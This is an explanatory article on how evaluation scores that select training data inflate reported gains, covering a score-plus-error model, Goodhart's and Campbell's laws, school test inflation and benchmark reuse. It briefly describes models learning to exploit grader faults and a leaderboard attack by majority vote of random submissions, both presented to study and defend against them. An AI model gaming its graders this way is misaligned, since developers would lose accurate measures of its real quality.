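# What happens to an evaluation once its scores start selecting training data

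## What an evaluation measures and how its scores come to select training data

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use evaluations to find out how good a model is. They also use the scores to decide what the next model trains on, and this second use can change what the scores mean.

Suppose a team wants its language model to give better answers. The team has the model write 100,000 answers, scores them with an automatic grader, and trains the model on the 10,000 with the highest scores. It then runs the same grader on the new model's answers, finds that the average score has gone up, and reports the gain.

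Some of the gain is probably real, but some may come from other things the grader happens to reward, such as length or a confident tone. The team cannot tell from its own figure how much is real, because the same grader picked the training answers and measured the gain.

### Evaluation, training and validity

An evaluation is any procedure that gives a model or its output a score. The score can come from an answer key, a program that runs code the model wrote, a human vote or a second language model (a "model judge"). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the format to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted to know whether the research it funded was making progress after years of large promises. DARPA gave researchers concrete problems and public training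 data, then scored their systems on unseen data.

A language model trains in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, much of it from the web. Post-training then shapes the model's answers and conduct. Supervision means any signal that determines what training reinforces. In pretraining the signal is the text itself, so the choice of documents matters a great deal. In post-training the signal is often a score. According to the second International AI Safety Report (2026), improvements in general-purpose AI come increasingly from techniques developers apply after the initial training. The report includes extra computing power among those techniques, so training on scores accounts for only part of the improvement.

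Validity is the degree to which evidence supports what people conclude from a score. It is a property of the conclusion, so the same benchmark can support one conclusion well and another badly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a coding benchmark built from problems on a popular tutorial site. The scores and rankings barely change from one run to the next, but the top models are the ones that trained on that site. Their scores reflect memory of particular solutions, so they don't establish that the models can code.

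Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a test score can represent performance on new questions of the same kind. The test data must be independent of the model, the questions must be a random sample from one population, and there must be enough of them. Using scores to select training data can violate the first condition even if no test question enters the training data. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that some dependence is tolerable, but it may make the margin of error much wider.

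### Where the scores do their selecting

Scores can shape training through five channels:

- Outputs: a team scores a model's answers and trains on the best of them. If it samples n answers to each question and keeps only the top one, the method goes by the name best-of-n.
- Documents: a team scores web pages with a small program, often one that has learned from examples of "good" text, and pretrains on the pages above a cut-off.
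- Teacher and parent models: a new model may learn from text that an older model (the teacher) wrote, or may start from the finished parameters of an existing model (the parent). If the team chooses the teacher or parent by benchmark rank, habits that earned the rank can pass to the new model.
- Training tasks: a team keeps the problems on which a model's scores are useful for training and drops the rest.
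- Whole training runs: a team trains several versions with different data or settings, compares them on a benchmark, and builds the next generation on the winner.

Teams vary widely in how strongly they select data through these channels. A team can score the candidates, filter them and train once. It can also repeat the cycle, with each new model writing the candidates for the next round, so whatever the grader scored highly in the first round is already common among the candidates in the second.

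A team that selects candidates by score can only keep what the model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning optimises directly against the score by using it in the training update. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes a group of answers to one question. Each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

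Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem, two right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and the updated model then writes the next group. After many such steps, the model may write answers that the starting model almost never would have, including some that exploit grader faults not exposed by any answer in the first batch. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, so teams have a practical reason to select tasks by score as well.

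A program can check answers in mathematics and code. For essays, open questions and long tasks, developers use model judges or reward models, which are trained to predict preferences. Yang and colleagues describe these scores as proxies for the real objective and warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stalls or declines.

### Splitting a score into quality and error

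A simple model makes the opening example precise. Write the score of an answer as

S = V + E

where V is target quality, the thing the team cares about, and E is whatever the evaluator rewards for other reasons. Suppose that V and E are independent across the candidate answers, and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of S is then 2, and its standard deviation about 1.41.

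The top 10% of a normal distribution lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The kept answers therefore have an average score of about 1.755 × 1.41, or 2.48. Quality (V) and error (E) contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so each accounts for half of that average, or 1.24.

Now suppose the new model learns to write answers like the kept ones, with the same average V and E. The original grader still gives its answers an average of 2.48, but an independent grader, whose errors are unrelated to the first grader's, gives them an average of 1.24. Half of the reported gain is score inflation, a rise in the score beyond the rise in quality. Researchers can't detect this with the original grader alone, so they use audit tests, which measure the same quality but played no part in the selection.

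A stricter cut raises quality and inflation together:

| Share of answers kept | Average from the original grader | Average from an independent grader | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 2.38 |

The gain splits evenly because quality and error have equal variances. With normal distributions, the share of the gain that is quality equals the variance of V divided by the variance of S. A better grader, with an error variance of 0.25, would lower the average reported score of the selected data from 2.48 to 1.96 but raise its average true quality from 1.24 to 1.57.

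### Which errors a model can learn

The new model keeps the full 2.48 only if it can learn E. If the grader gives higher marks to long answers, for example, the answers kept for training are longer than the rest. The model learns from them to write long answers, even to new questions, and the grader gives those higher marks too. A question format can have the same effect, since training on one layout can help on every later question that shares it.

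Pure noise has a different effect from a lasting preference. It arises, for example, when a human rater presses the wrong button or a model judge gives the same answer different marks on different days. Noise tends to raise the scores of the answers that are kept, but it doesn't depend on their text, so the new model can't learn it. The noise in the new model's own scores averages zero, so the original grader gives its answers 1.24 on average, the same as the independent grader. Real graders have errors of both kinds. If half the variance of E came from a lasting preference and half from noise, the original grader would give the new model 1.86.

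Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same distinction with a longer formula, in which a response depends on the intended ability, an irrelevant cause shared by many test items, and a remainder specific to each item. Adding more items averages out the remainder but not the shared cause, and if nobody has observed that cause, a single benchmark cannot separate it from ability. The remainder may not average out if the same items appear in both training and the final test, because a model can then memorise their quirks too.

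Noise can still mislead a team about the score it used for selection. If 20 training runs produce models that can each answer half of all questions of some kind, chance alone gives each model's score on a 500-question benchmark a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 54% on average. A team that picks that run and publishes its score overstates the model's ability by about four points, although the model has learned nothing false. On 500 new questions, the model would score about 50%.

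Repeated selection makes the lasting kind of error more serious. If a second round starts from the new model, with the same spread of quality and error as before, keeping the top 10% again raises the original grader's average to 4.96 and true quality to 2.48, which doubles the inflation. The problem gets worse when answers vary less in quality, for instance because most are already correct. If the variance of V falls to 0.25 while that of E stays at 1, the same selection adds only 0.39 to quality and 1.57 to error. A loop can therefore mostly improve the model at first and later mostly inflate its score, with the score rising by similar amounts throughout.

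### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists described the problem well before language models existed. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, stated his law in a footnote for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. According to his memoir *Whither Now?*, the footnote was jocular and said that when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". The remark appears in Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper on the troubles that followed Britain's 1971 monetary reform. Goodhart (2006) uses the softer wording that the regularity will "tend to collapse" under such pressure.

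The regularity linked the public's holdings of money to incomes and interest rates. The Bank's economists had found it quite stable in 1970, and the Bank used their work as one argument for replacing direct limits on credit with control through interest rates. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew much faster than the relation implied, though the relation for narrow money held. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in most developed countries, where the worst breakdown almost always came in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

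This comparison is suggestive because the measures that central banks did not prefer serve as a rough control, but it does not isolate the effect of using a measure. Goodhart's own explanation relies heavily on the reform, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits, while critics blamed loose monetary policy.

AI papers usually quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A University of Cambridge web page on the law's history credits this restatement to Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin. This version is stronger than the 2006 wording, and too strong as a general rule, because in the worked example the score became a target and half of the gain was still real.

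The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a related law in a 1976 paper, later reprinted in the *Journal of MultiDisciplinary Evaluation*. Campbell (2011) holds that when social decisions rely more heavily on a quantitative indicator, people come under more pressure to falsify it, and the indicator is more likely to damage the very activity it was supposed to track. These are two separate harms, and Campbell speaks of "laws" in the plural. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that the police solve, illustrate both. Some departments under pressure didn't record complaints until they had solved them, which made the rate misleading. Some burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to extra burglaries, perhaps including ones they had not committed, which made the justice system less just. In AI training, the corresponding harms are a score that no longer means what it did and a model that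 has become worse.

Campbell calls the evidence "predominantly anecdotal", and neither law specifies how much validity a measure loses, how fast it loses it, or which conclusions still hold afterward.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, also model a score as the sum of quality and independent error, and let the cut-off rise without limit. The result depends on how often very large errors occur. If errors are normally distributed, the quality of the selected answers keeps rising. If very large errors are common enough, and sufficiently more common than very high quality, the gain in quality eventually shrinks to nothing, because nearly every answer above the cut-off is there because of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a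 strong form, in which it does harm. They also prove that the frequency of extreme discrepancies determines which form applies.

Developers who optimise a model directly for a score often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when very large errors in the score are common, a model can earn a very high score with little of the usual penalty while its quality stays low.

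All this depends on assumptions about error that are hard to check. Commenters on the 2023 post objected especially to the assumption of independence. A grader may judge ordinary answers well but fail completely on an answer written to manipulate it, so its error depends on the kind of answer. Even changes to the assumptions that look harmless can matter. In one example from the discussion, errors are normal for middling answers but absent for very good and very bad ones. Strong selection then favours the middling answers, since only they can get a large boost from error, and average quality stops rising. The mathematics shows what can happen, but predicting what a real grader will do requires measuring how quality changes as selection gets stronger.

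### Three conclusions from one score

The amount of validity that selection destroys also depends on the conclusion. People commonly draw three from a benchmark score.

One conclusion is about the absolute level of performance, for example that the model gets 80% of such questions right. Any learnable error makes that figure too high by the full amount it inflates the score.

Scores are also used to rank models. If every developer has trained toward the benchmark equally hard, each score is inflated by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same. For ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, Freiesleben and Zezulka find rankings much better supported than absolute scores. But if some developers have used the benchmark to select training data more than others, the ranking can be wrong. A model with a quality of 1.24 and a learned error of 1.24 scores 2.48, so it outranks a better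 model with a quality of 2.00 and no learned error.

The last concerns performance on other tasks, and it can fail even when the level and the ranking are both sound. For example, a model may have become better at writing short functions, which its coding benchmark tests, but no better at finding bugs in a large program, which the benchmark doesn't test.

Whether a skill counts as quality (V) or error (E) therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Skill at four-option questions is quality for someone predicting the score on next year's edition of the same exam, but much of it is error for a hospital that wants to know whether the model can help with patients. The independent check has to fit the conclusion too. New questions in the old format can test the prediction about next year's exam, but only work that resembles the hospital's can test whether the model can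 help with patients.

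## School tests whose scores decided what was taught

Schools provide a long, well-measured record of what happens when scores start to influence training. During the 1980s, many American states and school districts that had used achievement tests to monitor pupils began holding schools accountable for the results. Some published each school's scores, and some later paid bonuses to teachers or refused diplomas to pupils who failed. Teachers responded by changing their lessons, which are the equivalent of training data for pupils, so the tests now affected the learning they were supposed to measure.

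Researchers could check the effect because pupils sometimes took a second test in the same subject, one that their teachers had little reason to prepare them for.

### A district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports on a large, poor urban district that let researchers test its pupils on condition that they did not name it. The district published each school's median score on a commercial multiple-choice test. It used one test, labelled Test C in the paper, until spring 1986, and a similar one, Test B, from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-grade pupils, aged about eight or nine, in 36 schools.

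The figures below are grade equivalents for the median school. A score of 3.7 is average for the spring of third grade, and each 0.1 is one school month.

| Subject | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Published maths scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed, then returned to their 1986 level. On the old test, however, the 1990 pupils were about four months behind the 1986 pupils. Reading scores also fell by about four months on the old test, but on the new test they never recovered from the initial drop.

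The drop in 1987 is weak evidence on its own, partly because Test B scored pupils against a more recent and stronger national sample. Comparing 1986 with 1990 on Test C avoids this problem because both years' scores are relative to the same national sample.

About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. Adjusted for the different national samples, the median pupil's maths score was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. The gap in reading was much smaller, with the median pupil at the 42nd percentile on Test B and the 38th on Test C. Schools also differed widely. In maths, five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, so the choice of test could change a school's rank as well as its score.

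To check whether pupils had tried less hard on a test that didn't count, the researchers gave another group a second version of Test B, with new questions in the same style. Scores came within one month or two percentile points of the official ones, so low effort probably explains little, although practice on the official test may have hidden some of the effect of low effort. Pupils' learning carried over to new questions of the same kind, but much less to a different commercial test.

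The researchers also wrote a test that matched Test B in content but included open-ended questions. They used results from two other districts to adjust for the harder format. Even after this adjustment, pupils scored lower than on Test B, by seven months in maths and three months in reading.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, argues that the evidence is thin and that the 1991 study does not identify its district or tests. Outsiders therefore cannot check the study directly. The secrecy had a practical reason, as another district had withdrawn weeks before testing for fear of the political risk of being recognised.

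### Kentucky's state test and the national sample

Comparisons of whole states use public results, usually from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests a sample of pupils in each state. Schools have little to gain or lose from NAEP, and each pupil answers only some of a large pool of questions, so teachers rarely prepare pupils for it.

Kentucky introduced its own test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), as part of a broad school reform. The state promised teachers reward money for better results (Education Week, 1998). Between 1993 and 1994 alone, the average score across five subjects rose from 26.4 to 33.2 points in grade 4 and from 27.9 to 38.4 in grade 12 (Education Week, 1994).

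In fourth-grade reading, scores on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994 while NAEP scores did not rise at all, according to a review by Ronald Hambleton and colleagues cited in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016). In maths, *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance of SSI* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004) compared the two tests in grades 4 and 8 from 1992 to 1996 and also found considerably larger gains on KIRIS, though the difference varied by grade. Across several studies, including one of Kentucky by Koretz and Sheila Barron, gains on state tests were two to six times as large as gains on NAEP.

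Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the early score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

Kentucky had built KIRIS around its own teaching standards, and many reformers hoped that such a test would be worth teaching to. Koretz (Education Week, 2008) uses Kentucky to argue that even good alignment with standards doesn't make a test safe to teach to, because teachers can still neglect important material that the test leaves out, even if every question is worth asking.

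Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, found a similar discrepancy in Texas, where pupils had to pass the state test to graduate. Between 1994 and 1998, racial groups gained 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations in fourth-grade reading on the state test, but only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. By comparison, pupils in small classes in Tennessee outscored those in large classes by about 0.25 standard deviations in third-grade reading. Black and Hispanic pupils in Texas gained more than white pupils on the state test, which narrowed the gap between groups, but gains on NAEP were about equal, so the gap there barely changed.

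The national difference is smaller, but it has lasted. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares two-year changes in state and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, leaving out 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic. It estimates that state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years while NAEP scores barely moved. After allowing for measurement error, it estimates the correlation between the two sets of changes at 0.74 to 0.83. States that improved more on one test tended to improve more on the other, so state results remained useful for comparing progress even though they overstated it.

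### What teachers changed

A test samples only a small part of a subject. When little depends on the score, pupils who do well on the tested skills usually do well on the untested ones, so the sample can represent the whole. Teachers who know what the test contains can make it less representative.

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) uses this idea to classify test preparation, and *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) sets it out more formally. Each skill has a test weight, which is how much the score changes when performance on that skill changes (the partial derivative of the score with respect to that performance). It also has an inference weight, which is how much the skill matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Scores can inflate when the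 two weights differ and teaching follows the test weights.

Teachers can raise scores by adding lessons, working harder or explaining things more clearly. Pupils then know more of the subject, which is what the test is meant to measure, and the gain should appear on any reasonable test of it.

Another response is reallocation, moving teaching time towards tested content. Suppose that ten topics matter equally and the test covers five. A teacher spends more time on those five, and pupils' mastery rises by 10 points on each of them but falls by 4 points on each of the others. The test score rises by 10 points, while mastery of the whole subject rises by only 3. Reallocation can improve or reduce target quality, depending on how much the neglected topics matter. Pupils have learned the tested topics, so the error is in treating those topics as typical of the rest.

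When the official measure is the share of pupils who pass, some teachers also shift their attention to those just below the pass mark. Studies reviewed by Koretz and colleagues found that these pupils made more progress on high-stakes tests, but not on low-stakes ones.

Coaching focuses on details of the test that are unimportant to the subject. For example, questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers because pupils can't work out square roots by hand. One preparation book for a Massachusetts test advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who memorises them can answer such questions without understanding the theorem. Such coaching adds little or nothing to target quality. It also makes the score for a single topic misleading, whereas reallocation may leave each topic's score accurate and distort only the total.

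Cheating raises scores without any learning. New York schools marked the state's high-school exit exams themselves, and *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* estimates that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near important cut-offs.

### What a gap between two tests can establish

An audit test can separate these responses because better teaching should raise scores on both tests, while coaching and cheating mostly raise scores on only one. Researchers generally compare gains rather than score levels, because levels may differ for harmless reasons. For instance, if pupils always try a little less on NAEP, their scores will be lower every year, but this won't affect the trend.

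The main weakness of comparing a state test with NAEP is that the two may cover different maths. A state might tell its schools to teach more statistics and less geometry, and test accordingly. Scores could then rise on the state test and stall on NAEP even though the schools had done what the state asked. Reardon and colleagues say the gap they found is consistent with both this kind of alignment and score inflation. A state's scores may fairly measure how well students learned its own syllabus and still overstate their progress in maths more broadly.

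Comparisons can also go wrong for technical reasons. Many use the share of pupils above a pass mark, and Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008) warn in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends* that the choice of mark can affect the apparent trend.

The group of pupils who take the audit test may also change. Kentucky's average in fourth-grade NAEP reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, but the share of pupils left out of the test rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. Lauress Wise used results from KIRIS, the high-stakes test, to check the audit by estimating how much the exclusions mattered. Federal officials then announced that the gain was statistically significant after all (Hoff, 1999, *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*).

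Koretz and Béguin propose putting audit questions inside the high-stakes test itself. An audit question on Pythagoras's theorem might allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number. Pupils who understand the theorem can still solve it, but those who only memorised the usual ratios can't. The reasoning behind rewritten versions of AI benchmarks is similar.

Koretz, Jennings and their colleagues tried the method in New York, where eighth-grade maths scores had risen nearly seven times as much on the state test as on NAEP. In many of the trials, the difference in performance between ordinary and audit questions was linked, as expected, to school poverty and to whether pupils had scored just below the pass mark the year before. Other trials found no effect. The method looks promising, but its sensitivity is uncertain because many of the samples were small or contained few audit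 questions.

### Evidence of real learning

Some of the gains were real. In Texas, fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than in the country as a whole. The state test exaggerated this improvement. Kentucky's later gain in NAEP reading also suggests some learning, although reading scores were rising nationally then too. Neither comparison can separate the effect of accountability from the effects of other changes in those states.

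The evidence about cause is better in North Carolina, where researchers could use changes in the state's incentive policy. *Teacher Value-Added and Economic Agency* (Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic, 2019) found that teachers' effort responded to the incentives and raised pupils' scores in the same year and in later years. The lasting gains suggest real learning, though lasting skill with the state's question formats could also explain them.

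Koretz and Béguin consider score inflation a serious problem, but they accept that an accountability system can do much more good than harm even when it distorts scores. A finding of inflation is therefore not enough to decide whether a state should abandon its test.

### Whether consequences belong to validity

Testing theorists disagree about how to classify the harm a test does. Samuel Messick counted the social consequences of using a test as part of the evidence about its validity. Michael Kane's sampling model is about the inference from performance on the test to performance in the wider subject. Koretz and Béguin build on Kane's model and argue that high stakes affect validity because teaching to the test makes that inference unreliable.

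Critics answer that consequences are a matter of ethics and policy, separate from measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab calls evidence about consequences the most controversial form of validity evidence. Its textbook also gives Denny Borsboom's stricter definition, under which a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores, regardless of what people do with the results.

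The two views differ when a school cuts music lessons to make room for maths. Pupils may get better at maths, and their maths scores may be accurate. On Borsboom's definition, the loss of music is not a flaw in the maths test, but on Messick's view it is relevant to whether the test should be used to judge schools. The loss is also the kind of damage to an institution that Campbell's law describes.

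The dispute matters much less for coaching. If scores vary because some pupils have memorised two ratios, the test has become a worse measure of mathematics on either view. A validity study done before the stakes were introduced can't rule this out, because teachers then had no reason to coach their pupils. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton therefore argue that gains on a high-stakes test need to be validated separately.

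## Shared machine-learning test sets that were reused for years

Machine-learning researchers also reused the same tests for years and kept whatever scored well, but the rankings of their models held up surprisingly well. Typically, everyone trained on the same public training set and reported accuracy on the same test set. Researchers published the designs that scored best and built the next designs on them. ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, was used this way for most of the 2010s. CIFAR-10 is a much smaller benchmark, with 10,000 test images and tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships.

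Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put them online for anyone to use, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, and each of those papers may rest on many unpublished trials. The test images stayed out of training, but the scores influenced which designs people copied or dropped, so later models did not meet Freiesleben and Zezulka's condition of independence from the test data.

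### How far reuse can distort a score

Suppose a test has n questions, and researchers choose k models before anyone sees a score. Each model's accuracy on the test differs a little from its true accuracy by chance. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound on how large these errors can be:

P(at least one of the k errors exceeds ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

If we fix the probability and solve for ε, the error grows like √(log k / n). With 10,000 questions and 1,000 models, the bound puts all 1,000 scores within 2.3 percentage points of their true values at 95% confidence. Because the error depends on the logarithm of k, a million models would raise the margin only to 3.0 points.

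This reasoning fails once researchers choose new models in response to earlier scores, because each score carries a little information about the test questions. Blum and Hardt show how much damage this can do with an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

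On a 10,000-question test, the kept lists average about 50.4% correct. The majority vote adds up their slight leanings towards the correct answers, so after 1,000 random lists, the final list scores about 57%. It would still score 50% on new questions.

The error from this attack grows like √(k / n), which is about 0.32 in the example. That is roughly twelve times √(log k / n), the expression for models chosen in advance. Both expressions omit constant factors, which is why the attack gains seven points and not 32. The difference in growth matters more than these constants, because a hundredfold increase in submissions multiplies √(k / n) by ten but increases √(log k / n) far less.

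This can happen without anyone cheating. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 test, or "holdout", records. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could truly exceed 50% accuracy. The analyst followed a common procedure, picking attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combining them into one model. With 500 attributes, the model scored over 63% on the holdout set. Hardt (2015), in a blog post also titled *The reusable holdout*, warns that a company's internal benchmark can become unreliable in the same way if staff repeatedly use it to choose models and settings.

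### Limiting what a test set reveals

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, is a rule for running a leaderboard. The organiser sets a step size, say one percentage point. When a team submits a model, the organiser compares its accuracy with the team's previous best. If the new model is better by more than the step, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the team sees its previous best score again.

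A team can then learn only from changes in its published score, and there can't be many of them. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100%, so with a step of one point the score can rise at most about 100 times, however many models the team submits. This limits the number of sequences of models that the feedback could lead the team to try. Blum and Hardt apply the bound for fixed models to all of these sequences at once and get a guarantee that depends on the number of submissions, k, only through its logarithm.

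| How researchers choose and score models | Growth of the error | Value for n = 10,000 and k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Models chosen in advance | √(log k / n) | 0.03 |
| Models chosen adaptively, with the Ladder | (log k / n)^(1/3) | 0.09 |
| Models chosen adaptively, ordinary leaderboard | √(k / n) | 0.32 |

In a simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, the attack quickly made an ordinary leaderboard inaccurate. A version of the Ladder that sets its own step size stayed within the range expected from chance.

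Under this rule, however, a team doesn't learn how far a failed attempt fell short. The guarantee also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the rule, which makes the guaranteed limit on error shrink faster as the test set grows.

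Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout suits analysts who want an answer to every query. The analyst can use the training data freely but can access the holdout data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as a model's accuracy, Thresholdout compares the training average with the holdout average. If the two are close, it returns the training average. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added.

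When the two figures agree, the analyst learns only that they agree, which is one bit of information, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics so that changing any one record barely alters the probability of any output. Because the analyst can learn almost nothing about individual records, they cannot fit a model to the quirks of those records.

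In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout reported the model's accuracy to within about its threshold of 0.04. When 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection to the label, the analyst could still find a good model. Thresholdout can handle a huge number of queries, but its protection ends once the training and holdout figures have disagreed on too many of them. That limit grows with the square of the holdout's size. *The Generic Holdout* compares this with ordinary adaptive reuse, where the number of safe queries grows only in proportion to the size of the data set.

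### What happened on new test data

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 had neither kind of protection. With k = 15,000 evaluations on n = 10,000 images, √(k / n) is greater than 1, so the worst-case formula allows any amount of error. Researchers needed new test data to find out how large the error actually was.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test sets for both benchmarks, following the original procedures closely, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed in largely the same order. The new images may have been somewhat harder, so the fall alone does not show that researchers had overfitted, meaning that they had tuned their models to chance features of the old images. If overfitting had produced much of the earlier progress, the most heavily tuned models should have lost the most accuracy, which would have changed the order.

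During competitions on the website Kaggle, teams see their scores on one part of the test data. Kaggle decides the final ranking on the rest, so those scores provide a check on the earlier ones. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores across many competitions and found little evidence of serious overfitting.

Blum and Hardt had already examined one of these competitions, a contest to predict the quality of photographs with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. The 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public part of the test data than on the hidden part. Overfitting would produce the opposite pattern, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. However, teams averaged only about nine submissions each, so this was a mild test of adaptive reuse. Blum and Hardt also compared the top public submission with the next nine on the hidden data. After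 correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first. Small differences at the top of a leaderboard may therefore mean little even when nobody has overfitted.

The most demanding check used ImageNot, a data set described in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Hardt's group matched ImageNet's size and number of classes but made everything else as different as possible. People had carefully curated ImageNet, whereas the group took ImageNot's images from a noisy web crawl and chose them only by the text of their captions. The group then trained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot from scratch. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each one's relative improvement over earlier designs was about the same. Because the group retrained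 every model, this result supports conclusions about designs but does not show that a model trained on ImageNet would recognise the objects in ImageNot.

Accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar data sets. Hardt concludes that model rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. State tests in American schools were also better for comparing progress than for measuring it.

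### Why the rankings held

One explanation is that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule without knowing it, as Blum and Hardt point out. They ignore the small differences that the attack works by collecting, so they learn little about the individual test questions.

Competing models also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a comparison between two models more reliable than either score alone. In the photograph competition, the best submissions failed on roughly the same items, so a harder set of photographs lowered all their scores together.

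Rankings can also agree with one another and still steer research in a poor direction. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* compares a benchmark to a compass, which can show the right direction without certifying how far anyone has travelled. A flawed benchmark would mislead a whole research field, though every model might still improve in the same order.

Hardt believes the field was mostly lucky and doubts the luck will last with language models. Developers now often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the top models. Tests also become harder to write and mark as models overtake the people who evaluate them. Model judges are doubtful substitutes for human evaluators because they favour their own answers. When the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for the judge's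 bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

The most important change for selection is that language-model developers each choose their own training data, often in secret, and can choose it with the test in mind. ImageNet researchers all used the same training set, so a better score usually meant a better method.

### When each developer prepares differently

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) aims to measure the effect of preparing models for the tasks in a benchmark. Some developers add question-and-answer examples to pretraining data or rewrite documents to look more like test questions. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark results to choose between mixtures of pretraining data. The paper calls all of these practices "training on the test task" and treats them as acceptable,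 or at least unavoidable. They differ from test leakage, in which a benchmark's own questions or answers enter the training data.

The researchers tested 56 base models, which had been through pretraining but not a separate post-training stage. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Most developers do not publish their data, so the researchers could not measure preparation directly. They split the models at November 2023, about when developers began to report such practices, and fitted this equation:

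accuracy = chance + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the point where scores begin to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

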